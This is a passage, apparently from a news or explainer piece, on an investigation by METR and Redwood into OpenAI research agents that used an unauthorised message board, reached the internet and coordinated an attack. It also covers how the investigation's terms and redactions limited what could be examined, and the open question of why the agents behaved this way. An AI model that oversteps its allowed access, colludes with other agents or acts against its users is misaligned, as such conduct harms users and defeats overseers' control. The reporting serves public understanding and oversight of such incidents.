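The terms of the investigation are open to objection. OpenAI set the period under review, supplied the data on request and could redact any non-public information except the outline of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report had more than 100 verbatim extracts from agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and the rest were omitted or paraphrased. METR and Redwood took no payment but accepted computing credits.

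Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that the investigators knew a damaging report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. No contract term would remove this pressure. They write that it influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

As a safeguard, the published report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI removed anything important that the report doesn't mention. According to the statement, it didn't. Readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important, but OpenAI couldn't hide a major deletion without their agreement. The investigators also noted in their drafts that the early data was incomplete, and OpenAI eventually supplied far more. The terms of the investigation seem to have narrowed what the investigators could examine more than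 they distorted the findings.

### What the records couldn't settle

The investigation doesn't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators mostly studied those that had used the message board. The 700 attackers were more than half of that group but a small share of all the agents. A May 2026 METR report documented 44 incidents at major AI companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions, so the attack wasn't an isolated case. But nobody can calculate a rate from those incidents without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

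Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including those that had coordinated the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but they don't know which one, or whether the agents would have gone on to do more serious harm.

The largest gap is the cause of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI says it trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of that training took place while agents were already using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The model may have learned during training that such shortcuts work, but neither report includes a test of this. To find out, researchers would have to train a similar model without the runs in which agents took these shortcuts, and see whether it still looked for other agents when its task was impossible.
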